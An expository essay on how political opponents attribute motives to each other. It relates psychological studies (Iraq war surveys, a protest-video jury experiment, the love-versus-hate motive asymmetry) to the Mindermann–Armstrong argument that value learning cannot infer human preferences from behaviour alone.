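# How political opponents explain each other's motives, and what their disagreement means for learning human values

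## How people read one another's motives, and the claim that they agree

Motive attribution is a judgement about why a person or group acted. People make such judgements all day, mostly without noticing. Suppose a manager emails her team about a meeting and leaves one member, Omar, off the list. She may have forgotten him, she may have known he had a deadline and wanted to spare him the meeting, or she may not want him there. The email is the same in every case, so anyone who explains the omission has to rely on something besides the email.

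Psychologists and political scientists have found that partisans and rival groups tend to credit their own side with good motives and the other side with hostile or selfish ones. This finding is in tension with some work on value learning, the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgements. That work relies on people interpreting one another similarly enough for their interpretations to reveal what humans want. Both could be right if people agree about simple acts but disagree about contested ones.

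### From an act back to a goal

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave an influential formal account of how people explain an action. Someone making a plan starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer who sees only the action reasons backwards to ask which goals would have made it a sensible choice. To do this, the observer has to assume that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently, given what they believe about the world.

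Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this exact:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior: how likely the observer thought the goal before seeing anything. The term before it is the likelihood: how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the total, so that the results add up to 100%. With some invented numbers for the manager's email:

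| What the manager wants | Prior | Chance she leaves Omar off | Product | After the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar at the meeting (she forgot him) | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | 25% |
| To spare Omar the time | 10% | 40% | 0.04 | 25% |
| To keep Omar out | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 50% |

After one email, the probability of a hostile motive has risen from 10% to 50%. If she leaves him off again the following week, and her motive has not changed, the same calculation gives a 78% probability of a hostile motive and about 2% for forgetfulness.

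The result depends on the priors, so a colleague who distrusted the manager beforehand would end up more suspicious than one who liked her. It depends just as much on how competent the colleague assumes she is. The 5% in the top row is the rate at which a manager who wants Omar present slips up. If she is scatterbrained and the rate is 40%, the probability after one email is 73% for forgetfulness and 18% for hostility. Baker and colleagues represent competence with a single parameter, β. An actor with a high β nearly always takes the best available step towards the goal, and the steps become noisier as β falls. They also call the backward inference "ill-posed", meaning that the evidence alone does not determine the answer.

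### Wants and competence, from behaviour alone

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how bad this gets when the observer knows nothing in advance about the actor's competence. They split a person into two parts. The reward, R, is what the person wants, expressed as a number for each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the more or less competent process that turns wants into actions. Together they produce the policy, π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

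p(R) = π

An observer sees only behaviour, and so can learn at most the policy π. The planner p and the reward R remain unknown, because many pairs of them yield the same π. Any reward is compatible with π, since for every R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly. An observer who picks a reward anyway and acts to maximise it cannot rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

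Choosing the simplest explanation may not rule out absurd pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing, and some absurd pairs are very short by this measure. One describes a person who wants nothing and whose planner just carries out π. Another describes a person whose only desire is to do exactly what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that any pair a human would find reasonable must be longer, since it has to specify in detail where the person is biased and by how much, but they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. A critic can fairly reply that human behaviour is itself complicated, and that a reasonable pair might still be the shortest way to generate it.

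The reversed pair is harder to escape. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now give that planner the opposite reward:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, much as −3 times −4 equals 3 times 4. In one account of the office, the manager wants her team to do well and usually chooses sensibly. In the reversed account, she wants to ruin the team but is so bad at it that she always picks the step a well-meaning manager would have picked. She sends the same emails under both accounts. The two programs differ in length by little more than an instruction to flip two signs, so a preference for short programs gives little reason to choose one over the other.

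Hardly anyone would take the second account seriously, but the manager's behaviour fits both accounts. The reason for rejecting the second must therefore come from what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, an assumption about wants or rationality that behaviour alone cannot establish.

Veedrac, an online commenter, reasonably objected that simplicity may fail to distinguish two abstract pairs but still distinguish a physical person who competently seeks good outcomes from one who is systematically inept at seeking bad ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answered that "this person has preferences R" is an interpretation an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Humans adopt the same interpretation of each other by instinct, which makes it feel like a fact. This won't convince someone who thinks brains contain identifiable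 goals. Still, the theorem concerns behaviour, and people who judge a politician's motives don't have access to the politician's brain.

Later methods for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour use extra information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning, training on examples where the reward is already known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward compatible with all of several imperfect demonstrators, given how far each falls short of the best behaviour.

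### Armstrong's reply: people share the machinery

One objection to the claim that people's motives can't be inferred is that people infer them constantly. They watch someone, form a view of what that person wants, predict the person's next move with fair success, and often hear the person confirm their view.

Armstrong's reply is that people manage it because they already share the missing assumption. He writes the idea as a formula:

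E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

K is the person whose motives are in question, and H and J are two people observing K. h_K is the history of K's behaviour in typical circumstances, as an outsider could observe it. ȟ_K is K's internal history, which includes the deliberations that only K has access to. E is what Armstrong calls an empathy module, the mental process that takes a history and estimates what the person prefers, and its subscript shows whose module it is. The sign ≈ means "gives roughly the same answer as". The claim is that two observers of K reach similar conclusions about what K wants, and that K reaches a similar conclusion by looking inward.

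In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives two reasons to expect people to agree about one another's motives. Humans have inherited much the same machinery for assessing each other, and they tend to assess other people with the machinery they use on themselves. Armstrong thinks the ability to predict behaviour evolved alongside this machinery and uses its estimates as input. If so, we would expect people to predict behaviour successfully whether or not those estimates correspond to anything beyond the shared machinery.

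The reply therefore does not refute the 2018 theorem. It identifies a normative assumption that people seem to use, and Armstrong proposes to adopt it openly: one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what they actually are. He also warns about areas where people's judgements diverge and about building the assumption into a machine. In the 2018 paper, Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's judgements of one another often correlate, which they take as a sign of shared assumptions. But to show that a reasonable account of a person must be complicated, they also cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, within a culture, and even within one person from one occasion to the next.

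The formula makes two claims that an experiment can test separately. The first, E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K), is that observers agree with each other, so two people who see the same act name the same motive. The second, E_H(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K), is that observers agree with the actor, so an observer names the motive that the actor reports. If the whole team decides that the manager snubbed Omar, but she sincerely says that she forgot him, the observers agree with each other but not with her. Her report doesn't settle what her motive was, because researchers have access only to what actors report, and actors can lie or misjudge themselves.

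### The evidence from simple scenes

Armstrong himself supports the claim only with examples. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, they are probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. A person close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. He suggests that most people would accept all of these, including the person described. That seems right, though he offers it as common experience, not data. In the first example, two witnesses can agree that the man is angry but disagree completely about whether he is defending himself against an insult or enjoys hurting people, and political opponents quarrel about that kind of question.

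In experiments by Baker and colleagues, sixteen people from MIT's volunteer pool watched a dot move across a grid towards one of three lettered goals. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien that could not pass through walls. A wall stood in its way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it. Across 99 animations, they judged by the dot's whole path, not just its latest step. In one case, the dot went around a wall that had a gap. Even at a point where its latest move fitted both goals A and B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

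An inverse planning model that allowed the alien to change its goal along the way correlated at 0.97 with the human judgements, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96, so most of the animations were easy. In another experiment, sixteen people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The same model reached 0.95 and the crude rule 0.91. Finally, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal, sometimes by an odd detour, and predicted its route from a new starting place. A model that allowed for a stop along the way reached 0.96, while a model limited to one fixed destination did no better than chance, at −0.03.

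These impressive figures measure how closely the model matched the participants' average ratings for each animation, not how much individuals agreed with one another. If half the participants were certain of goal A and the other half were certain of goal B, the average would be an even split, and a model that predicted an even split would fit it perfectly despite their total disagreement. Extreme averages do provide some evidence about individuals, since a group can put nearly all its weight on one goal only if most of its members do. Averages for the ambiguous animations provide very little. The study could not measure agreement with the actor, because the dot had no goal of its own to report.

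Later studies have largely kept this measure. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, observed that researchers had usually judged such models by their correlation with human ratings of artificial scenes, often after tuning the models to raise it. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between a model and people's decisions about when to watch an expert agent in a game. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, came closer to testing whether people agree. They asked 100 people to guess which English word an agent was spelling with lettered blocks, and compared their model with the spread of the guesses as well as the average. They also repeatedly split the participants into halves and measured how much the two halves' guesses overlapped. But random halves of a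 divided population would also produce similar spreads of guesses, so this overlap doesn't show whether individuals agree.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) also used inverse planning, in *Help or Hinder*, to model how people decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another. *What people learn from punishment* applies the method to how observers infer an authority's motives, given what they already believed.

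The best simple test of whether observers agree with the actor about the actor's intention is an older study. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (2005), Barrett, Todd and colleagues had pairs of people in Berlin steer two arrowheads around a screen with an assigned intention (chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing). Twelve other German adults watched the arrowheads and named the correct intention 75% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. On an easier task with two options per clip, German adults scored 80% and Shuar adults, from a hunting and gardening society in Amazonian Ecuador, scored 79%. The similar scores are strong support for the idea that people share the mental machinery for reading intentions, at least from movement.

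But the design made motives easier to read. The researchers paid the movers for being readable, and used only the 24 of 240 recordings that earlier judges had found clearest. In a previous version, with more directive instructions and no such payment, accuracy was only 49%. Even with the 24 clearest recordings, viewers mistook fighting for playing in 6 of 48 trials, and playing for fighting in another 6. People in a real conflict have no comparable incentive to make their intentions plain, and some have reason to hide them.

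The evidence that individuals agree is firmer on the narrower question of whether a behaviour was intentional. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated a 1997 study by Malle and Knobe with samples of 46 and 817 people. Participants rated whether various behaviours were intentional, some from the actor's perspective and some from an observer's. Agreement between raters was high across both perspectives, although those taking the actor's perspective gave higher ratings on average. But people can agree that an act was intentional and still disagree about why it was done, as when opponents accept that a party meant to vote against a bill but dispute its motive.

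### What a contested case would have to show

A contested case counts against Armstrong's formula only if the observers judge the same act with roughly the same information, because the formula predicts similar answers only for the same history. The observers must say why the actor did it, not just whether they approve. The researchers must also report each rival group's answers separately, since a pooled average could hide the disagreement between them.

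Agreement between observers would then fail if the motive people name depends on their side, and the gap between the sides is clearly larger than the usual variation within each. Agreement with the actor would fail if observers name a motive that the actor does not report, which a whole side could do unanimously. A difference between the sides is a bias in the sense of a systematic tendency in answers, but neither result would show who is mistaken without further evidence.

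A defender could reply that the formula covers only typical circumstances, and that political conflict is not one. But that would exclude the cases in which people most disagree about what others want. The weaker claim, that one person's reading of another is "informative", is harder to refute. If opponents always overstated hostility by the same amount, anyone who knew the amount could subtract it and learn something true about the motive. The weaker claim fails only if a rival gives much the same answer whatever the actor's motive was.

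## The Iraq war and a filmed protest: one act read two ways

President George W. Bush's decision to start a war in Iraq suits such a test well because it was a single public act by one person, and people on both sides of the argument had a theory about why he did it.

Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005) collected those theories in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*. In two studies of American and Canadian respondents, people who opposed the war attributed more selfish motives to Bush than its supporters did. A third study found a similar bias when respondents judged the motives behind ordinary citizens' attitudes to the war. A fourth found the bias on other issues, including abortion and gay marriage, though mostly among people highly involved in the issue.

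According to a press report quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*, both pro-war and antiwar Americans described people who agreed with them as acting on ethics and principle, and people who disagreed as acting on narrow self-interest. People can also be cynical about motives without taking sides. In an experiment reported in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants expected characters in fictional stories to do whatever satisfied the characters' worst motive. But such cynicism would lower everybody's opinion of Bush, so it would not explain why people's opinions of him depended on their views of the war.

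So the two sides disagreed about Bush's motives, at least in degree. "More selfish" is a comparison, and both sides may have thought he acted partly on principle and partly for himself. A fair test of Armstrong's formula would also require everyone to have seen the same evidence, and they hadn't. Supporters and opponents of a war tend to follow different news and trust different people.

The ratings of ordinary citizens also help show whether observers explain a person's motives as that person would. If war supporters say that their side acts on principle and opponents say that it acts on self-interest, the opponents' explanation differs from the one supporters would give. The supporters were describing their allies, not themselves, but this probably makes little difference, because a study described below found that people tend to explain their allies' opinions much as they explain their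 own.

None of this shows who was wrong. Nobody can verify Bush's motives, and an unflattering explanation may be accurate. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), reviews experiments in which people's assumptions about others' self-interest were sometimes accurate and sometimes exaggerated. In one of them, students predicted how many flowers they and their fellow students would buy for a campus charity. They expected self-interest to affect the others but not themselves, and they were right only about the others. In another line of research, people overestimated how much money would influence prospective blood donors. If the charity result carried over to politics, each side would be judging its opponents accurately and its own members too favorably.

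### Distrust first, or opposition first?

Reeder and colleagues found a correlation between opposing the war and seeing selfish motives behind it. They describe it as a tendency to think worse of people who disagree with us, which makes the disagreement the cause. But the same correlation would appear if seeing selfish motives led people to oppose the war. Someone who already believed that Bush was out for himself had a good reason to oppose it, since much of the case for war rested on trusting his government's claims. Party loyalty could also have led a committed Democrat both to distrust Bush and to oppose the war, without either opinion causing the other.

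The study of ordinary citizens makes the reverse explanation less plausible. People might well turn against a war because of the president's motives, but they seem much less likely to do so because of the motives of neighbours who support it. Similarly, most people presumably form a view on abortion before they form a view of the people on the other side. Party loyalty could still be the cause in every case, though, and to rule it out researchers have to control what people disagree about, not just ask about more issues in a survey.

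### One film, two protests

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit brought by protesters against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately for their cause. Both parties agreed that the key evidence was a video. After watching it, the jurors reported what they had seen and decided whether the protesters had broken the law.

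Half of the jurors believed they were watching a protest against abortion outside an abortion clinic. The other half believed they were watching a protest outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then excluded openly gay and lesbian people from the American armed forces. Both groups saw the same footage, apart from edits that changed the apparent cause.

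Neither description was true. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan explains that the team looked for stock footage that could pass for either protest and found none, because the two kinds of protesters tend to look so different. Then members of the Westboro church, known for preaching against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew large crowds of counterdemonstrators. The team cut its film from 90 minutes of footage of this. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever description they heard.

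The researchers also sorted the jurors by cultural outlook, on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with rank and established authority) to egalitarian. The other runs from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (the needs of the group come first). A passage from the paper that a commenter posted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, gives the share of jurors in three of the four resulting groups who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians:

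| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |

The fourth group, hierarchical communitarians, moved in the same direction as the hierarchical individualists. They tended to reject the claim of blocking when they thought the building was a clinic and to accept it when they thought it was a recruitment centre. Jurors disagreed in similar ways about whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces.

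People with opposite outlooks sometimes gave similar answers. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were 48 percentage points apart on whether they saw protesters blocking people when they thought the protest was at a recruitment centre, but only 6 points apart when they thought it was at an abortion clinic. In the abortion clinic case, a majority of both groups saw blocking.

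The experiment assigned each juror a description of the protest at random, so it settles a question that the Iraq studies left open. The egalitarian individualists who heard one description were on average similar to those who heard the other, including in their party loyalties and their general trust of protesters, and both groups watched the same film. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the 31-point gap must therefore come from what they believed the protest was about. The conduct in the film also could not have caused their views on abortion.

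The experiment did not assign participants' outlooks at random, however, so it leaves open why the description had this effect. Kahan and colleagues think people are unconsciously motivated to see threats and obstruction in behaviour that expresses an idea they find offensive. But a juror with no such motive could also have given different answers. Suppose the footage is twice as likely if the protesters mean to intimidate people as if they only mean to persuade them. A juror who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of intimidation should now put it at 33%, and one who started at 60% should now put it at 75%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same film, but they still disagree because one expected worse of that kind of protester.

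Kahan and colleagues' results could come from such expectations if egalitarians believe that anti-abortion protesters tend to block doors and hierarchical people believe the same of protesters against the military. Both beliefs may have some basis in fact, or each side may have learned its belief from its own news. Which explanation is right hardly matters for Armstrong's claim that observers agree, because people can use the same process to read motives and still reach different answers if they start with different expectations.

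### What the jurors disagreed about

The jurors' disagreement was partly about motive. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, reports that the law in the case banned *intentionally* obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who wanted to use the building. It also quotes a summary by Kahan and colleagues. In that summary, some jurors saw dissent "intended only to persuade", while others saw intimidation meant to interfere with other people's freedom.

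Yet the published percentages concern the protesters' conduct, namely whether they blocked anyone or screamed in anyone's face. Jurors who disagree about that are disagreeing about what happened, before they consider why. A defender of Armstrong's formula could therefore say that the jurors do not contradict it, since they were in effect working from different histories. This defence is fair, but observers can only interpret the behaviour they believe took place. If political opponents come away from the same short film with different accounts of that behaviour, the condition for the formula to apply will often fail in politics, even when everyone has access to the same evidence.

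The idea for the experiment came from a football match. Princeton played Dartmouth in 1951 in a rough game, with injuries on both sides and more penalties against Dartmouth. Hastorf and Cantril questioned students at both universities a week later and published the results in 1954. As Wühr, Fasold and Memmert (2020) recount in *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons*, most Princeton students said that Dartmouth had started the rough play, while most Dartmouth students blamed both teams. Princeton students who watched a film of the game counted twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by their own team. Dartmouth students counted slightly more by Princeton than by their own team.

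Hastorf and Cantril suggested that the two groups had in a sense seen different games. Later research makes this doubtful. Huff and colleagues studied supporters of Borussia Dortmund and Bayern Munich as they watched their clubs play the 2013 Champions League final. The supporters' emotions differed, but their eye movements, how they divided the match into events, and what they remembered of it did not. Wühr and colleagues conclude that rival fans probably see the same rough play but evaluate it differently, because there is no objective standard for how rough is too rough.

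Offside does have an objective standard, so Wühr and colleagues tested how supporters judge it, using still pictures of an imaginary match between Dortmund and its rival Schalke. Supporters of both clubs reported offside less often when the forward wore Dortmund's yellow than when he wore Schalke's blue, partly because blue forwards were easier to judge. But the difference was much larger among Dortmund supporters. The researchers attribute the effect of loyalty to response bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of how well a person can tell the two situations apart. A juror unsure whether a protester had blocked someone could have the same bias, and report blocking without having seen anything the other jurors missed.

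### When the events never happened

Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021) ran the closest later test of the protest result, reported in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*. Their study can separate error from mere disagreement, though it is not a strict replication because they did not vary the cause of the protest. They showed 351 American adults the same 87 seconds of film from the Women's March in Washington, a large, peaceful protest the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. They then asked how many times various things had appeared in the film, including nine unflattering things that had not appeared at all, such as protesters fighting, burning things or breaking windows.

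The 109 Trump supporters reported an average of 1.61 of the nine, and the other 242 participants reported 0.90. About 14% of Trump supporters recalled someone breaking windows, compared with about 5% of the others. The two groups did not differ in how often they reported harmless things that were also missing from the film, such as pets, so Trump supporters were not simply more careless. Trump supporters also rated the protesters' behaviour as more extreme, at an average of 2.25 compared with 1.61 for the others on a scale from 1 to 5.

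These differences are real but modest. About 86% of Trump supporters correctly reported no broken windows, and on average they rated the march in the lower half of the extremity scale. The gap of 0.64 points between the groups' ratings is smaller than the typical spread within either group (a standard deviation of 1.23 among Trump supporters and 0.95 among the others), so knowing how someone voted would give only a rough idea of how extreme they found the march. This is weak evidence that agreement between observers breaks down, if the standard is that a gap between the sides should clearly exceed the usual variation within them.

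Hennessey and colleagues also point out that some participants may have reported bad behaviour to express their dislike of the protest, without remembering any. The film showed only a liberal cause, but the researchers expect liberals to make the same kind of mistake about conservative protesters. They cite a meta-analysis in which liberals and conservatives showed nearly equal partisan bias.

How people see a protest depends on the police response as well as on their politics. In a survey experiment reported in *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025), observers were more likely to call protesters violent when the police turned out in force. They probably treated the police presence as a clue to what the protesters were doing. Observers who all see the same police could therefore agree perfectly and all be wrong, which is one reason not to treat agreement as proof of accuracy.

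### How disagreement becomes evidence of bias

Different expectations and loyalties can explain why opponents judge an act differently, but not why they then become suspicious of each other. The usual explanation for that suspicion is naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, unreasonable or biased. The psychologists Ross and Ward set out the theory in the mid-1990s, and Pronin and colleagues developed it in 2004.

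Anna and Ben are two invented neighbours in the months before the Iraq war. Anna has read about the threat from Iraq and concluded that the war is necessary. This feels to her like a response to the facts, just as seeing grass as green does, so she expects any reasonable person who knows the same facts to agree.

Ben disagrees. Anna's kindest explanation is that he hasn't heard the facts, so she tells him. He listens and still opposes the war. Anna can no longer attribute his opinion to ignorance, or to the facts, which she thinks support the war. She concludes that the cause must be something about Ben. Perhaps he hates the president, or believes whatever his friends believe. Ben, meanwhile, has told Anna the facts as he sees them and is reaching a similar conclusion about her. Lee Ross, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, warns that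 this reasoning makes people expect too much of dialogue between enemies. Each side assumes the other will agree once it hears the truth, and takes continued disagreement as a sign of bias.

Ben could tell Anna that he has examined his conscience and found no hatred of the president, but it would not help much. When people wonder whether they are biased, they look inward and usually find nothing, because most biases operate outside awareness. They take this as good evidence that they are objective. When somebody else reports the same experience, they treat it as a hypothesis to weigh against what they know of that person. Pronin and colleagues call this the introspection illusion. In one of their studies, Harvard students said that looking inward would be a more useful way to check themselves for bias than applying general theories of human behaviour, but that the general theories would be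 more useful for other students.

This is a direct problem for the part of Armstrong's formula in which observers agree with the actor. Observers can learn about the actor's private deliberations only if the actor describes them. If observers discount that description whenever they disagree with the actor, they lose the information that could bring the two answers together.

If Anna is certain that the war is necessary, it is reasonable for her to treat Ben's opposition as evidence that something has gone wrong in his thinking. Her mistake is to start from certainty. Ben's disagreement is also some evidence that she is wrong, and she gives it no weight. She may also overestimate how much information they share. *Political polarization* (2023) suggests that people forget that their opponents may have different information. Once someone assumes that both sides had the same information, bad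 values or bad thinking are the main explanations left for the disagreement.

### Testing naive realism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ross, Pronin and Lin asked people which of five policies towards Afghanistan they favoured, from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. Half the participants then explained their own position, and half explained why other people held the same position. Both groups gave nearly the same account, in which logic and knowledge of the region mattered a lot and things like wishful thinking mattered little. Participants saw more bias behind the policy they considered next best, and much more behind the one they liked least.

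In another study, Stanford students stated their views on ten issues and then read an anonymous fellow student's answers. The more they disagreed with the other student, the less they thought that student's views were based on good reasons (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was only weakly linked to seeing those views as biased (0.18), which is a harsher judgment than doubting the reasons behind them.

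Both studies are correlational, like the Iraq surveys, but Pronin, Lin and Ross also created a disagreement themselves. They gave pairs of people a supposed test of social intelligence, then told one partner they had done well and the other they had done badly, whatever their real performance. People with high scores tended to call the test valid, and people with low scores tended to call it invalid. Each thought the partner's opinion of the test was more self-serving than their own. The disagreement came from made-up scores, so it can't have grown out of an earlier distrust of the partner. Here, disagreement did lead people to suspect a self-interested motive. They were right that the scores had swayed their partners, but they failed to see that the scores had swayed them too.

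Most of this evidence is about bias, and a biased person may still mean well. Anna could think that Ben is misled by his friends but sincerely wants peace. Concluding that he is selfish takes a further step, and naive realism alone doesn't explain when people will take it. Reeder and colleagues discuss two other possible causes of the bias they found. People may want to think well of their own group, or they may find it easier to justify their own opinion if the other side has bad reasons for its view. The results fit both of these explanations as well as naive realism. People may also attribute a disagreement to their opponents' lack of intelligence without suspecting a bad motive.

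### Who is most suspicious

In Reeder and colleagues' fourth study, mostly people who were highly involved in the issue were suspicious of their opponents. Similarly, a press report quoted by Stanford CIS (2007) remarks that people who don't care about sport roll their eyes when fans insult the principles and parentage of rival fans. Armstrong's claim could therefore still hold even on divisive subjects, because people with little at stake may interpret motives the same way. But they may agree only because they haven't thought about the matter much. If they all give cautious answers near the middle of the scale, they will appear to agree whether or not they have any insight into the actor.

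Moral conviction seems to have a similar effect to involvement. A moral conviction is an attitude a person experiences as a matter of fundamental right and wrong rather than taste or custom. According to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, people who hold such attitudes feel they are as obviously true as 2 + 2 = 4. If so, naive realism should be especially strong for moral convictions, because people can accept that someone else prefers a different wine, but a denial that 2 + 2 = 4 seems to them to need an explanation.

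In *Why Disagreement Obstructs Constructive Dialogue*, Reifen Tagar (2014) tested the connection in four studies of different disagreements. The more moral conviction people felt about their position, the more likely they were to see their opponents as less morally motivated than themselves. People who saw their opponents this way also distrusted them more, wanted more distance from them and were less willing to work with them. This held even after Reifen Tagar controlled for how able people thought their opponents were.

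Perceived threat may matter too. In two studies reported in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (2025), people who felt more threatened by a rival group rated its motives as worse, but rated their own group's no differently.

All three patterns come from comparing people who already differed in how much they cared, how morally certain they were or how threatened they felt, so cause and effect could run in either direction, as with the Iraq war. Someone who comes to believe the other side is acting in bad faith has a new reason to get involved, to see the dispute as a moral one and to feel threatened.

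## Democrats and Republicans on love and hate in party conflict

People can think their opponents are biased, or even selfish, without thinking those opponents hate them. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked American partisans about hatred directly. They distinguished two motives for fighting a rival group: ingroup love, which is wanting to help one's own group, and outgroup hate, which is wanting to harm the other. A party's members might block a budget to protect their own supporters or to humiliate the other party, and the vote would look the same.

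Waytz and colleagues predicted that people would attribute their own side's part in a conflict mainly to love for its members, and the other side's mainly to hatred of its opponents. They called this pattern the motive attribution asymmetry and found it among Democrats and Republicans, and in the much more violent conflict between Israelis and Palestinians.

### Rating one's own party and the other

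In their first study, 285 Americans filled in a questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Chance decided whether each participant rated their own party or the opposing one. Participants thought about that party's conflicts with its rival and scored how far each of six feelings motivated it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Empathy, compassion and kindness towards the party's own people made up the love score. Dislike, indifference and hatred towards people in the rival party made up the hate score. The averages were:

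| | Love of its own people | Hate of its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Opposing party | 3.53 | 4.56 |

The two rows nearly mirror each other, but all four averages lie within 0.6 points of 4, the middle of the scale. On average, participants saw a mixture of love and hate in both parties and disagreed about the proportions.

Comparing the rows shows how closely outsiders agree with a party's own members about its motives. Members rated their own party's hatred of its opponents at 3.63, while people rating the opposing party put it at 4.56, 0.93 points higher. For love, the outsiders' rating was 0.94 points lower than the members'. If outsiders saw a party's motives as its members report them, both gaps would be close to zero.

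The gap on hate is about four fifths of a standard deviation (the two ratings have standard deviations of 1.10 and 1.17). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random participant rating the opposing party would give a higher hate score than a random participant rating their own party about 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Opponents clearly disagree with the actors about the actors' motives, but only in part.

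The table pools the two parties, and only 19% of the participants were Republicans, so the top row mostly shows Democrats describing Democrats and the bottom row mostly shows Democrats describing Republicans. A strict test would compare Democrats' ratings of Republicans with Republicans' ratings of themselves. The study had only about 54 Republicans, and roughly half of them rated their own party. In their supplementary material, Waytz and colleagues report no sign that the pattern differed by party. That makes the pooled comparison a reasonable substitute, but with so few Republicans they could have missed a sizeable difference.

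The participants were also young (28 on average), mostly male and recruited online, so they don't represent American partisans in general. The three hate items did not correlate strongly. Their reliability was 0.59, where values near 1 mean that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Indifference fit least well with the other two items, dislike and hatred, because it is a more passive attitude. Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern when they left indifference out.

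The question named no particular conflict, which is a harder problem. A Democrat rating Republicans may have thought of a government shutdown, while a Republican rating Republicans may have thought of a campaign against a tax. If so, their different answers would not contradict Armstrong's formula. The jurors in Kahan and colleagues' experiment at least watched the same film. The Democrats and Republicans were also speaking for their parties, and many had presumably done little in party conflicts beyond voting.

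Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error. That reading suits the table, because it contains no independent measure of how much either party hates the other. Members may flatter their own party as much as opponents malign it. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the pattern a misperception. To support that stronger claim, they need evidence of what motivates partisans, such as experiments in which people can spend money to harm a rival group.

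### The same pattern in 2018 and 2019

Hughes and Stewart say in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* that nobody had replicated the asymmetry before them. They put nearly the same questions as the original study to 635 Americans in December 2018 and to another 641 in 2019. Three months later they questioned the 2019 group again and got usable answers from 500. In the hate score, they replaced indifference with disdain, which helped raise the score's reliability to 0.92 in the 2018 sample. Republicans made up 26% of the 2018 sample and 43% of the 2019 sample, a larger share than in the original study.

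The asymmetry appeared again each time and was slightly larger than in the original study. Partial eta squared here measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the balance of love and hate depends on the party people are rating. It was 0.23 in the original study and 0.26, 0.26 and 0.32 in the new data. Hughes and Stewart did not preregister their studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. This matters little for the asymmetry, a large effect they were trying to repeat, but more for their new finding about threat, where the data supported one of three competing hypotheses they had set out.

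The replication makes it very unlikely that the original pattern was a fluke of one small sample. It does less to clarify what the answers mean, because its questions also didn't specify a conflict.

Hughes and Stewart measured threat by asking participants how far they agreed with 24 statements, such as "the other party holds too many positions of power". They then subtracted each participant's hate score from their love score. In the 2018 sample, people one standard deviation above average on threat rated the other party about 1.2 points worse on this combined score than people with average threat scores did, but their ratings of their own party differed by only 0.04 points. The differences were similar in the 2019 sample, at 0.9 and 0.04 points.

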